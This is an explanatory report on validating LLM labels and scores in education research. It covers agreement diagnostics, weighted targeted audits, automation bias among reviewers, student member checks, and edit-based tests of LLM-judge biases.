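# Validating LLM labels and scores in education with targeted audits, agreement diagnostics and predictive validity checks

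## Labels, scores and the three kinds of evidence

Researchers and education companies use large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to turn records of teaching into data. A model reads a transcript or a student's written answer and returns a category or a number. Trained people have long done this work, but they are slow, and too expensive to use on large collections. The output may be used to study which tutoring moves help, give a teacher feedback, mark a student's work or train an automated tutor. Validation is the work of finding out whether the output is good enough for its intended use.

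### What the models produce

The smallest output is a label on a single turn of talk. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) reproduces part of a maths tutoring session in which a student adds up −4u, −6u, −2u and −5u and answers 17u instead of −17u. The tutor replies, "Not quite." An annotator marks that turn as an implicit sign of a student error, because the sign comes from the tutor's words and not from the software's "incorrect" message.

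A rating covers a whole lesson. The Instructional Quality Assessment, an established observation instrument, includes a four-point scale for how well a teacher connects pupils' contributions. A discussion gets a 4 if the teacher at least three times connects contributions and shows how the ideas relate, and a 1 if the teacher makes no attempt to connect them. In *Analyzing Large Language Models for Classroom Discussion Assessment*, Tran, Pierce and colleagues (2024) had two LLMs produce such ratings from transcripts.

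*Beyond Agreement* (Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger, 2025) gives an example of a scored open answer from tutor training. The trainee reads about Aaron, a student who has made a mistake in maths, and writes what they would say to motivate him to learn. An LLM scores the reply. A matching multiple-choice question offers replies ranging from "That's not right" to one that thanks Aaron for his effort and suggests solving the problem together.

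The risks depend partly on the model's role. As an annotator, it applies the same categories as human raters to the same material. LLMs agree well with people on categories like explicit questions, but smaller models do much worse on categories such as "theorizing" or "reflection". People who see the model's label first may also adopt it even when it is wrong. As a judge, the model assesses the quality of an essay or a tutoring dialogue. If a second model checks the judge, their agreement may only reflect shared tendencies, a problem that Thomas and colleagues call circular validation. A model can also write labelled training examples where real ones are scarce, but another model trained on them also learns their quirks of style.

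### Constructs, codebooks and reference sets

*When Youth Enter The Chat* (Santos-Deonizio, Malamut and colleagues, 2026), from a Stanford University project, shows how such labels are made. The team wanted to measure how multilingual students talk in middle-school maths classes. They needed constructs, the qualities that the labels should capture, such as being off task, making a mathematical claim or disagreeing with a classmate's reasoning. They also needed a codebook, the written definitions and decision rules that human or model raters apply. Their codebook defines "Off-Task" as talk that does not pertain to the assigned task or to how to engage with it. Six current and former educators applied the codebook to five transcripts containing 41,196 utterances in total. This produced a reference set, a set of cases labelled by people against which the team could compare a model's labels.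 The team tried three models on it and kept the best, GPT-5.1. The model's prompt contained the definitions, along with three examples and three counter-examples for each code.

The comparison used the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R). Precision is the share of the model's "off-task" labels that the experts had also given, and recall is the share of the experts' "off-task" labels that the model found. F1 reaches 1 only when both do. For off-task talk, precision was 0.734 and recall was 0.921, so F1 was 0.817. F1 for the other common codes ranged from 0.473 for disagreeing to 0.947 for asking a question. Some of the early shortfall came from inconsistencies in the experts' reference labels. F1 for questions rose by 0.23, mainly because the team removed these inconsistencies.

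The researchers then asked the students about the labels. Ximena, an eighth-grader, had just worked out that she needed to divide 91 by nine when she told her friend that math "pisses me off". This counted as off-task, but when she watched the clip a few weeks later, she disagreed: "I was talking about math but not in a good way". The experts had rejected about a quarter of the model's off-task labels in the reference set, so this label might be an ordinary error. But Ximena's objection is to the definition of off-task, and a better prompt would only make the model apply that definition more faithfully. The study followed only four students in one classroom, so it can't show how often students would contest their labels, and students have their own reasons for not wanting to look off-task. Still, frustration with a problem is plausibly part of working on it, and a researcher who counts it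 as disengagement may misjudge who was engaged with the math.

The scores for questions and for disagreement differ partly because the two labels require different amounts of inference from the rater, though rare codes are also harder. A low-inference label is close to a tally, such as whether the tutor used the student's name or how many words the student spoke. A high-inference label requires the rater to interpret context, for example to identify confusion or productive struggle, or to decide whether a student who says nothing for ten seconds is thinking hard or has stopped paying attention. Thomas and colleagues note that high-inference ratings, such as those of the quality of scaffolding (temporary support that helps a student do the reasoning), are often more closely associated with later learning, but raters find them much harder to agree on.

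### Why agreement is not enough

Reliability is how consistent labels or scores are across raters, runs of a model or equivalent items. Validity is how far the evidence supports a given interpretation and use of them. Labels can easily be reliable without being valid. Suppose a team defines student engagement as raising a hand, an example from Thomas and colleagues. Two observers who count hands will agree almost every time, and a model trained on their counts will agree with both. All of them will miss the student who follows the lesson closely without raising a hand. Agreement statistics cannot reveal this omission because the observers and the model all use the same definition.

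Disagreement is just as ambiguous. One experienced teacher may call a hint good scaffolding while another, with an equally defensible view of teaching, thinks it gives away the answer. Their disagreement lowers reliability even though neither has made a mistake, and forcing them to choose a single label discards information about the construct. Low agreement is a serious problem for someone who wants stable estimates across thousands of lessons, but much less of a problem for someone who wants a few clear examples for a training course, since the rare cases on which the raters agree may be exactly the examples they need.

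Education researchers have nevertheless tended to treat agreement as an entrance test. If two people's labels match closely enough, usually on a coefficient such as Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement, the labels become "ground truth" and training can begin. Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger attacked this habit in their 2025 position paper and collected five alternatives or supplements:

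- comparative judgement, in which raters say which of two answers is better instead of marking each one;
- annotation schemes that allow several labels for one item;
- comparison with experts instead of with fellow annotators;
- prediction of an outside measure, which the authors had tried by setting LLM scores on open answers against multiple-choice results;
- what they call close-the-loop validity, meaning evidence that a system built on the labels improves learning.

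The paper relies on agreement more than its title suggests. Part of its case for comparative judgement is that raters agreed more when they used it. Its case for expert review includes a rise in agreement from 0.486 to 0.851 after the experts discussed their disagreements, though we would expect discussion to raise agreement. More importantly, the experts reviewed only items where a group of LLMs disagreed with the original label. This makes the study a targeted audit, which is a human review of cases chosen because errors there are likely, informative or would have serious consequences.

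### The four shifts

The 2026 paper, by the same three researchers and two colleagues at Cornell University, turns the criticism into four proposed changes in practice, or "shifts". One is to use agreement coefficients to find where and why raters disagree, instead of treating a value such as kappa above 0.8 as a pass mark. Statistics and error tables used in this way are agreement diagnostics. They may lead a team to revisit a vague definition in the codebook, or show that a construct can reasonably be interpreted in more than one way.

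Another shift is toward fuller reporting. Thomas and colleagues cite a review of research on AI in higher education in which 51.5% of the articles lacked any reliability figures or coding protocol, and they object to the stock sentence that raters discussed their disagreements until kappa reached 0.80. They want papers to describe the raters' expertise, how the codebook was developed, how the team settled disagreements and the rules for dividing a recording into units. Those rules matter because two raters can notice the same student error but place it a few seconds apart, and a standard coefficient then counts the difference in timing as a disagreement about teaching.

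The paper's third recommendation, which is specific to LLMs, is that teams audit them for known biases, such as an LLM judge giving higher scores to answers with citations or tidy formatting, and set up workflows that send doubtful labels back to people. Teams should also ask whether a person who reads the model's explanation could predict its verdict, because a model can reach the same score as a human for reasons that no teacher would accept. The remaining recommendation is to add evidence of validity and effect to measures of agreement. This means using labels that record the annotator's uncertainty, checking against outside measures, and running trials of whether a system trained on the labels improves learning. Such a trial tests the whole system, so a good result doesn't necessarily mean that the labels were right.

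The three kinds of evidence in this report's title come from a single sentence on LLM annotation, in which Thomas and colleagues recommend "targeted audits, agreement diagnostics, and predictive validity checks" together. They do not explain how to combine the three, how much of each a project needs, or what to conclude when they conflict. Their paper is an argument with illustrations and does not compare projects that follow the four shifts with projects that do not. It does give a good reason for wanting more than one kind of evidence. If a model labels frustration as confusion, its labels may still predict low marks, because the two states tend to occur together. The labels would then pass a check against marks, though a person reading the transcripts might well notice the mistake. Thomas and colleagues suggest testing a sharper prediction, namely whether the label predicts the particular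 kind of error that confusion should produce.

### Older roots

Specialists in educational testing once spoke of separate validities for separate kinds of test, with content validity, for example, reserved for achievement tests. Shepard (2016) describes how reforms that began in the 1970s replaced these with the single question of whether a test is valid for a stated use. The psychologist Samuel Messick influentially defined validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the conclusions and actions that people base on a score. Michael Kane made this more of a procedure, in which one writes down the claims that lead from the score to its use and then looks for evidence for and against each.

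*The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), the joint code of the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education, takes the same view. It treats the phrase "the validity of the test" as a mistake, since a maths test that places students in the right course may be unfit for evaluating their teachers. Users of an admission test for an advanced course, for example, would want evidence that the course requires certain skills, that the test covers them, that writing ability does not distort the scores, and that high scorers do better in the course. Strong evidence on one of these points does not make up for missing evidence on another, which is probably the best argument for combining kinds of evidence on LLM labels too.

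The 2014 code also avoids the phrase "predictive validity", because it treats validity as a single judgement and prediction as one type of evidence. Research on AI in education still uses the phrase to mean how well a label or score predicts a criterion, which is a separate outside measure such as a later test. Some theorists object to the modern definition itself, because it combines what a score means with whether anyone should use it. Shepard defends combining them because a test's design already depends on its intended use. The code is now being revised. NCME's *President's Message* (2026) for June reported that the revision was on track for public comment in early autumn and announced a task force on validity, fairness and quality in AI-integrated assessment.

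Researchers in automated scoring made a similar argument well before LLMs. In *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012) asked for agreement between human and machine scores, associations with independent measures, evidence that scores hold up across tasks and test forms, and an examination of the consequences for subgroups of test takers. Their agreement threshold of 0.70 has been widely used since. A team that reports only agreement for an LLM therefore provides less evidence than this framework asked for.

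### Kane's approach on LLM ratings

Tran and colleagues give an example of the fuller version in *Multi-Dimensional Performance Analysis of Large Language Models for Classroom Discussion Assessment*, an extension of their 2024 paper. They wanted to use the scores only to find out whether a coaching programme for teachers had improved classroom discussion, and they set three conditions for that use. First, the scores had to cover aspects of discussion that matter in theory. Second, they had to agree reasonably with human raters and stay much the same when the model ran again. Third, they had to lead a researcher to the same conclusion about the programme as human scores did.

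The data were 112 transcripts from a randomised trial with 31 teachers in Texas, eight of whom had received the coaching. With human scores, the coaching had a statistically significant effect on students' use of evidence and explanation and on the overall quality of discussion. Scores from BERT, an older kind of language model that the team had trained for the task, gave the same two results. Of the four LLM set-ups that agreed best with the human raters, only one reproduced both effects, even though the four matched or beat BERT's agreement with the raters in nearly every comparison. For overall quality, the estimated effect of coaching on growth was 1.29 with human scores and 1.21 with BERT, but between 0.13 and 0.85 with the LLMs. The LLM estimates were smaller partly because the LLM scores were less spread out. Adjusting for the spread brings the best set-up close to the human result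 but leaves the weakest far below it.

I would not read this as a verdict on LLMs.

Mistral and Vicuna were small open models from 2023, far weaker than those now available. With 31 teachers, a real effect can easily miss statistical significance, and most of the LLM estimates were in the same direction as the human ones. The set-ups that beat BERT on agreement mostly did worse at the task the team wanted the scores for, and this mismatch between the two tests carries over to newer models.

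The table sets out what each kind of evidence can establish about a label or score, and the errors that would get past it.

| Kind of evidence | Question it answers | Data it needs | Error it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted audit | Are the labels right in the cases where errors are likely, informative or costly? | Chosen cases with enough context to judge them, and qualified reviewers; for conclusions about the whole collection, also each case's known chance of selection | Errors in kinds of case that nobody chose; a fault in the codebook that the reviewers accept |
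| Agreement diagnostics | Where do raters, human or model, disagree, and in what pattern? | Independent labels from two or more raters on the same cases | A mistake that all the raters make alike, such as equating engagement with raised hands |
| Predictive validity check | Does the label forecast an outside measure, and does it add anything to what prior achievement already forecasts? | Labels linked to a later test or other criterion for the same students, with their earlier results | A label that captures the wrong quality but goes with the same outcome, such as frustration labelled as confusion |

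## Targeted audits: which cases people check and how

Suppose a tutoring company has recordings of 20,000 tutor turns and wants to know how often its tutors ask students to explain their reasoning. An LLM reads every turn and flags 2,000 of them as "asks the student to explain". The company can't afford to have people read all 20,000, so it pays a few experienced tutors to check some of them. How much the company learns depends on which turns the tutors read and whether they can see the LLM's labels while reading.

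### Drawing the sample

An audit starts from an error that someone is worried about. The company may worry about false flags, such as "Let me explain why we flip the sign", where the tutor does the explaining, or about missed moves, such as "Hm, where did the 12 come from?", which asks for an explanation without using any of the obvious words. False flags can occur only among the 2,000 flagged turns, and missed moves only among the other 18,000, so the company samples the two groups, or strata, separately.

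It then sets every turn's inclusion probability, the known chance that the turn enters the sample. It decides to review 200 flagged turns and 400 unflagged ones, which gives each flagged turn a 1 in 10 chance and each unflagged turn a 1 in 45 chance. A computer picks the turns at random within each stratum. If a reviewer swaps a dull turn for a more interesting one, the stated probabilities are no longer true, and later calculations that use them will be wrong.

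The reviewers see all 600 turns in shuffled order, with enough surrounding conversation to judge each one, and apply the codebook's definition without seeing the model's label. Two people judge each turn independently. The company settles disagreements through adjudication, a stated procedure such as a ruling by a third tutor who also can't see the model's label. After adjudication, the reviewers accept 150 of the 200 flagged turns and find 12 missed moves among the 400 unflagged ones.

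### From the sample to the whole corpus

Each reviewed turn stands for 1/π turns in the corpus, where π is the probability that it was selected for review. A flagged turn stands for 10 turns and an unflagged turn for 45.

| | Flagged turns | Unflagged turns |
|---|---|---|
| In the corpus | 2,000 | 18,000 |
| Reviewed | 200 | 400 |
| Inclusion probability | 1/10 | 1/45 |
| Real requests to explain, in the sample | 150 | 12 |
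| Real requests to explain, estimated for the corpus | 150 × 10 = 1,500 | 12 × 45 = 540 |

Precision is 1,500/2,000, or 75%. Recall is 1,500/(1,500 + 540), or about 74%. Without the weights, recall would be 150/(150 + 12), or 93%. This is too high because unflagged turns make up 90% of the corpus but only two-thirds of the sample, so the sample contains too few of the misses. Precision is the same with or without weights because it depends only on flagged turns.

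The model's raw count of 2,000 flags is close to the estimated 2,040 real requests, but only because 500 false flags happen to nearly cancel out 540 missed requests. The errors may not cancel out for an individual tutor. The model would produce false flags for a tutor who keeps saying "let me explain" and would miss requests from one who prefers "where did the 12 come from?"

The estimate of 540 is also very imprecise because it rests on only 12 of 400 turns, or 3%. The standard error is √(0.03 × 0.97/400), or about 0.85 percentage points. The usual 95% interval runs from 1.3% to 4.7%, or roughly 240 to 840 missed moves in the corpus, so recall could be anywhere from about 64% to 86% even if the 1,500 were exact. Wilson's interval, which suits small counts better, gives about 310 to 930 missed moves. The 1,500 is more precise, with a margin of only about 120 either way.

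If the company can pay for more reviews, it should spend most of the money on unflagged turns. If reviewers checked 1,600 of these instead of 400 and still found missed moves in 3%, the estimated range for missed moves in the corpus would narrow to about 390 to 690. Using the extra 1,200 reviews on flagged turns would make the precision estimate almost exact but would not improve the estimate of missed moves. Even if reviewers had found no missed moves in 400 unflagged turns, the corpus could still contain about 135.

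The real uncertainty is probably larger still, because the interval assumes that the 400 turns are independent. Turns from one tutor resemble each other, so if the company saves time by reading 20 turns from each of 20 sessions, it learns less than it would from 400 scattered turns. The weights also magnify reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers wrongly count 1 in 100 ordinary turns as misses, that adds about four false misses to the sample and about 180 to the estimate, a third of the total. A second reader should therefore recheck the 12, mixed in with ordinary turns so that the reader can't guess the answer.

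### Ways of choosing cases

Splitting the sample by the model's label is only one option. The table compares it with six others, and many audits combine several.

| How the team chooses cases | What this is good at finding | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the whole collection | Overall error rates, and kinds of error that nobody expected | Detail on uncommon labels, because few of them turn up |
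| By predicted label | False flags and missed cases, with control over how many of each group people read | The true recall, if nobody weights the results |
| Extra cases from rare classes | Whether a label such as "tutor admits a mistake" works at all | Unflagged examples scattered through a very large pool |
| Low model confidence | Borderline cases, which often expose a vague definition | Errors that the model makes with high confidence |
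| Disagreement between models | Cases where at least one model is probably wrong | Errors that the models share |
| Student subgroup | Differential error, meaning labelling error whose rate depends on the group of students or on the outcome | Problems in a group that nobody recorded |
| Cost of an error | Mistakes that would change a student's grade or a tutor's appraisal | Small errors common enough to distort totals |

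A simple random sample of 600 turns from the whole corpus would measure missed moves somewhat better than the company's split of 200 flagged and 400 unflagged turns, because about 540 of the turns would be unflagged. Only about 60 would be flagged, so the margin of error on precision would grow from 6 to 11 percentage points.

Selecting cases by confidence directs people to doubtful labels, but a team first needs a usable measure of confidence. In a 2024 study by Wang and colleagues at Megagon Labs, an industrial research group, a separate verifier model scored each LLM label and people relabelled the lowest-scoring ones. The verifier used features of the text, the label and the LLM's explanation, and it identified wrong labels better than the LLM's own output probabilities did. This method is an efficient way to spend a fixed correction budget, but it provides little evidence about the accuracy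 of the high-scoring labels because nobody checked them.

The same gap affects any hand-picked set. Suppose a reviewer searches the company's unflagged turns for the phrase "how did you get" and finds 30 missed moves. This shows that the model misses a common way of asking for an explanation, which may help the person rewriting the prompt more than a precise error rate would. But the reviewer can't estimate an error rate from these 30 cases, because the search covered only turns where errors seemed likely. Missed moves with unusual wording had no chance of being selected, so weighting can't correct for their absence.

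A team can focus an audit on suspicious cases and still estimate error rates for the whole corpus if every case has a known, nonzero chance of being reviewed. It might review every turn that could affect a tutor's appraisal, half of the low-confidence turns and 1 in 50 of the rest. Reviewed turns from these groups then get weights of 1, 2 and 50 respectively. Because of the weight of 50, a single unexpected result in the last group can change the overall estimate a lot.

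### A stratified audit of chatbot conversations

Weighting can also change results in real data. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Informal learning emerges in everyday human–LLM interaction*, used models from the GPT-5.1 family to label 491,685 turns that people typed to chatbots. The label of most interest was "constructive", for turns in which the user tests, revises or extends an idea, for example by asking whether a bug would still occur if a cache expired first. The model gave this label to 4.9% of the turns.

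The audit covered 600 user turns, 100 from each of six settings (coding and writing conversations in three collections). Half of the turns had the label "constructive". Precision was 0.963 and recall was 0.884 against labels confirmed by people, and the paper presents both as support for the measure.

The precision is reassuring. The recall has the same problem as the 93% in the tutoring example, because constructive turns were ten times as common in the audit as in the corpus, and the paper describes no weighting to correct for this. Its counts imply that people judged 38 of the 300 turns without the model's constructive label, or nearly 13%, to be constructive. If that rate held across the roughly 467,000 such turns in the corpus, the model would have missed more than 50,000 constructive turns and found about 23,000. Recall would be around 30%, and the share of constructive turns would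 be closer to 16% than 5%.

These figures are rough because they treat the six settings alike, although the largest has over 20 times as many user turns as the smallest, and because they assume that the reviewed turns were typical of their label groups. Chen and colleagues don't say that they drew turns at random within each group. If they favoured borderline turns, 13% is too high. Their comparisons, such as the finding that coding conversations contain more constructive turns than writing conversations, could hold despite low recall if the model misses a similar share of constructive turns in every setting, but the pooled audit results don't show whether it does.

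Weighting matters less for a common label. In the same project, people checked 450 opening turns for whether the user had framed the conversation as a chance to learn. They rejected 69 of 300 positive labels and found 8 missed cases among 150 negatives. Since the model gave the positive label to 32% of conversations, weighting lowers recall only from 0.97 to about 0.87. Unweighted recall is most likely to mislead when a label is rare, because a small error rate among the many negatives can produce more misses than there are correct labels.

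### Why reviewers should not see the model's label first

Reviewers who are shown the model's label and asked to correct it may accept it even when it is wrong, a tendency researchers call automation bias. A person who sees "asks the student to explain" beside a turn starts from that reading and needs a reason to reject it. The early experiments used models that are now obsolete, but they tested human behavior, which has probably changed less.

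In the 2024 study, people labelled texts with no help, with an LLM's label, or with its label and an explanation. Help made people more accurate when the LLM was right, but a wrong label made them less accurate than people who had worked alone. Adding an explanation to a wrong label made no difference. This harm did not show in overall accuracy, which was highest with the label and explanation on one of the two tasks and did not differ significantly between conditions on the other. According to Megagon Labs, teams need to decide carefully when explanations help. The case against showing labels is stronger in an audit, because the purpose of an audit is to find the turns the model gets wrong.

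In one experiment, a model's suggestions sped up the tagging of school mathematics problems but may have made the tags less accurate. Ren, Pardos and Li (2024), in *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Skill Tagging Speed but Degrades Accuracy*, asked 22 undergraduates to match 30 sixth-grade problems to skills in the Common Core, a set of standards used in many US states. Half of them saw three suggestions from a model that predated today's LLMs. The suggestions cut the average time per problem from 44 seconds to 23.5 and the share of answers that exactly matched the expert tags from 17.6% to 11.5%.

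The study's evidence for a loss of accuracy is stronger or weaker depending on the unit of analysis. Treating each of the 660 responses as a separate observation gives a p-value of 0.004. But the experiment assigned people to conditions, 11 to each, and comparing people gives 0.117, which is weak evidence. Both groups were also poor at the task. The model's suggestions had a much clearer effect on what people chose. At the finest level of skill, answers overlapped with the suggestions 81% of the time in the group that saw them and 41% in the group that did not.

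*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), a larger and newer experiment, shows how this affects an evaluation. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and collected over 7,000 annotations from 410 online workers. In the main experiment, workers assigned themes to 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about health and vaccines. Five people judged each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Depending on their group, workers saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted in the answer form. A control group saw no suggestions.

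The suggestions did not save time. Workers in the control group took 54 seconds per quote, while those who saw GPT-4's suggestions took between 66 and 79, though an added question about how helpful the suggestions were may account for some of the extra time. Workers with suggestions felt more confident, and they accepted the suggestions so often that the distribution of labels changed significantly. GPT-4 then scored significantly better when judged against labels it had helped to produce, so an audit run this way would overstate the model's accuracy. Ordinary quality control might not reveal this, because about 12% of answers to the built-in comprehension checks were wrong, with no significant difference between workers with and without suggestions.

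These were crowd workers on a subjective task, and experienced tutors with a clear codebook may resist suggestions better. Some teams accept the risk to save time. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked an LLM's sentiment and emotion labels on 40 texts and agreed with the model between 70% and 80% of the time. When the labels were hidden, agreement fell slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so the team kept the labels visible. The comparison was small, with only two annotators and no written definitions, so it can't rule out a serious bias. The slight fall in agreement is also consistent with visible labels having pulled the annotators towards the model.

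Reviewers can infer a label even after its column is deleted. If the company sends its 200 flagged turns in one batch, reviewers will soon work out that every turn was flagged. They can also infer labels if they know that they are reading only disputed cases.

A compromise is to show reviewers the model's answer after they have recorded their own. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on identifying attributes of speakers from text in several languages, revealed model outputs only after annotators' first judgement. The model caught things that annotators had overlooked, such as the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian. A second look is useful because people overlook things in long transcripts. But if reviewers reconsider only the cases where the model disagrees with them, every revision moves towards the model's answer. Audit teams should keep the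 first judgements and report agreement before and after the second look.

### Adjudicating disputed cases

Nahum and colleagues' expert review, in which agreement rose from 0.486 to 0.851, is a good example of blind adjudication. It covered 11 datasets of yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a text was factually consistent. According to Thomas and colleagues, two experts independently judged each item whose LLM label differed from the original, in random order and without seeing either label. They then discussed each disagreement until they reached consensus.

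Both figures are values of Fleiss's kappa, a version of the statistic that allows for more than two raters. The 0.486 comes from items chosen because they were contentious, so the same experts would probably have agreed more often on a random sample. The 0.851 can't show that two new experts would reach the same answers. The procedure does produce a considered label for each disputed item and a record of where the definitions were unclear.

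Experts reviewed only disputed items, so the audit also missed any mistakes that the LLMs and the original annotators shared. Adding a random sample of undisputed items would give an estimate of how many such errors remain.

The choice of reviewer also matters. In the same project, crowd workers had a kappa of 0.074, barely better than chance. Thomas and colleagues recommend involving experienced educators in defining the construct and settling disputes, and they cite BROMP, an established method for observing students' engagement. Before collecting data, BROMP observers must be certified, which requires a kappa of 0.6 with a certified trainer. An education company could require the same of people who review LLM labels, though certifying reviewers against one trainer also teaches them that trainer's blind spots.

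### Asking the students

Experts who agree with each other may still misread what a student was doing. In a member check, researchers ask the people whose words they have labelled whether the label fits. Ximena's objection to "off-task" came from a member check. Santos-Deonizio and colleagues first had each of the four students go back over an excerpt and say what they had been doing, thinking and feeling, then showed them the labels and asked whether they agreed. The students accepted most of the labels, and the researchers sorted the objections by whether they concerned the model's use of the codebook or the codebook itself.

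Diego, another student, raised both kinds. When he counted aloud, "Sixty. Seventy.", the model labelled this as a mathematical claim. He said he was just counting, and a claim is when "you're saying that's the answer". The researchers thought the codebook already made this distinction and the model had failed to apply it. Another time, he said, "I feel like it's twenty-eight for some reason", and the model again labelled it as a claim. Diego said it was a guess, and asked "There's no guess?" when he learned that the codebook had no such category.

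The codebook defines a claim as a statement of fact or a conjecture that can be proved false or not, so the model's label for the guess is defensible. As with Ximena's objection, the question is about the codebook, and the researchers would have to decide whether guessing differs enough from claiming to need its own code.

A student's account should not automatically overrule the label. Memory fades in the weeks after a lesson, and some constructs concern how an utterance functions in the conversation as well as what the speaker meant. A classmate who hears "I feel like it's twenty-eight" may respond to it as a claim. In the tutoring example, the tutor who asked "where did the 12 come from?" may have wanted an explanation, while the student heard a hint that 12 was wrong. This difference matters if the company wants to know whether students get chances to explain themselves, and further expert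 review of the transcript would not reveal it.

### Breaking a label into checkable parts

A reviewer who rejects a label often can't say why the model chose it. *EduBehaviors* (Bernado, Trindade Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by replacing one difficult judgement with many small ones. An LLM marks a set of assertions about each turn as true or false, and a separate rule combines the answers into a label.

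For the label "asks the student to explain", the assertions might be that the turn makes a request, that the request is to the student, and that it concerns a reason or a method. The rule could require all three. If the model applies the label to "Let me explain why we flip the sign" because it marked the turn as a request, the reviewer can see the mistake, which Bernado and colleagues call a predictive error. If the reviewer agrees with every assertion but still rejects the label, the error is definitional, and the team needs a new assertion or a different rule. Changing only the rule requires no new LLM calls, since the stored answers can be recombined.

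The researchers tested the method on 14,341 teacher turns from 50 mathematics lessons. Experts had already sorted the turns into seven categories. The researchers used 203 assertions, 100 of which only recorded whether a turn contained a particular word, and fitted the rule by logistic regression on the experts' labels. When Claude Opus 5 marked the assertions, agreement with the experts reached a kappa of 0.756, compared with 0.58 for the best earlier result from prompting a model directly.

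That comparison favours the new method somewhat. The earlier result came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, which saw only a coding manual and a few examples, while the new rule learned from thousands of expert labels. The weakest of the five models tested, GPT-OSS 120B, still scored 0.648, above the earlier 0.58, so a stronger model doesn't fully explain the improvement. A conventional classifier trained directly on expert labels had an F1 of 0.76, about the same as the best set-up's 0.764. The assertions mainly add a way to investigate mistakes.

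The best set-up made 1,654 errors. Replacing Opus 5's assertion answers with the majority answer across models would have corrected 331 (20%), and using some other single model's answers would have corrected another 408 (25%). No such swap could fix the remaining 915 (55%). Bernado and colleagues take these as a sign that the assertions or the rule need work, but some may have occurred because all five models misjudged the same assertion or because the expert label was wrong. Even small assertions can be hard to judge. Median agreement across the models was 0.52 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The researchers therefore advise users to have people audit the assertions even when the models agree on them.

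### Acting on the results

The tutoring company's next step depends on how it plans to use the flags. If it shows tutors their flagged turns as examples of good practice, the 500 false flags are the main problem, and someone could read each turn before a tutor sees it. If it wants to compare tutors, it has to know whether errors affect some tutors more than others, and 12 missed moves are far too few to tell. It would need a new sample stratified by tutor or group of tutors.

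Correcting only the 50 false flags and 12 missed moves that the reviewers found would leave an estimated 450 false flags and 528 missed moves in the corpus. The reviewed sample is more useful as a measure of the remaining error, which a researcher can use to adjust later estimates. It can also guide a new prompt, perhaps after the team has edited a few turns to see which words trigger the flag. But once the company has rewritten the prompt to fix errors in those 600 turns, they are no longer a fair test of it. The company then has to run the new prompt on the whole corpus and draw a fresh sample.

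## Tests of whether a label responds to the right features

An audit of sampled turns shows how often the model is wrong, but often not why. If the model misses "Hm, where did the 12 come from?", it may be relying on words such as "why" and "explain", or it may tend to miss short turns. The tutoring company can find out by editing the turn and running the model again.

### Editing a turn in two ways

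A surface edit changes a text's wording, length, formatting, dialect or order but not the construct, which is the quality the label is meant to capture, so the label should stay the same. The label should change after a construct edit, which alters that quality and as little else as possible.

| Version | Tutor's turn | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "Can you tell me why we flip the sign?" | Asks the student to explain |
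| Surface edit | "ok so can u tell me why we flip the sign here" | Asks the student to explain |
| Construct edit | "Can I tell you why we flip the sign?" | Does not ask the student to explain |

The construct edit only swaps who explains to whom. A model that flags any question containing "tell" and "why" will label the surface edit correctly but mislabel the construct edit.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a rate for each kind of edit. Invariance, S, is the share of surface edits after which the label stays the same. Sensitivity, R, is the share of construct edits after which it changes. If J(x) is the model's label for text x and Tx is the edited text, then S = P[J(x) = J(Tx)] over surface edits and R = P[J(x) ≠ J(Tx)] over construct edits.

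Suppose the company takes 100 turns that the model flagged correctly and writes one edit of each kind for each turn. The label changes after 6 surface edits and 55 construct edits, so S is 0.94 and R is 0.55. After the other 45 construct edits, the model still flagged the turn even though the tutor no longer asked for an explanation. The company should also test the opposite change, for example by turning "Let me explain why we flip the sign" into "Let me hear you explain why we flip the sign". It should report those results separately, because a model may add flags more readily than it drops them.

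Neither rate is enough by itself, because a useless model can look good on either one. A model that gives every turn the same label has perfect invariance but no sensitivity, and one that changes its label after every edit has the reverse. The team also needs to run some turns twice without editing them, since labels can change by chance. When Chen and colleagues had seven models regrade the same sentences at the setting meant to make output most repeatable, one model gave the same grade only 41% of the time.

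Whether an edit is harmless depends on the construct. Adding "Take your time" shouldn't affect the label "asks the student to explain", but it could reasonably affect a label for encouragement. People should therefore confirm the effect of each edit without knowing which version is the original. In Chen and colleagues' project, a model was supposed to pad sentences harmlessly, but it added phrases like "as is well known", which make a new claim. Even after the team removed such phrases, its three annotators disagreed so much about the longer versions that the team dropped length edits from the test.

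### Position, length and formatting

Early research on LLM judges focused on surface edits. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) described position bias, a preference for the answer in a particular place, and verbosity bias, a preference for longer answers even when they are no better. The researchers tested for verbosity bias with repetitive versions of 23 answers that contained numbered lists, and the padding affected GPT-4's verdicts less than those of the other models. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) found that swapping two answers was most likely to change GPT-4's verdict when it had given them similar scores. Researchers soon added authority bias, a preference for citations, and beauty bias, a preference for tidy formatting, both of which Thomas and colleagues want teams to check for. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues,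 2024) automated the edits for 12 possible biases.

Position bias now varies greatly between models. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges by showing them each pair of answers in both orders, and measured the bias as the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons won by the answer shown first. It was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. Qwen's test-retest reliability was 0.992, among the highest of the judges, so running it again would not have revealed the bias.

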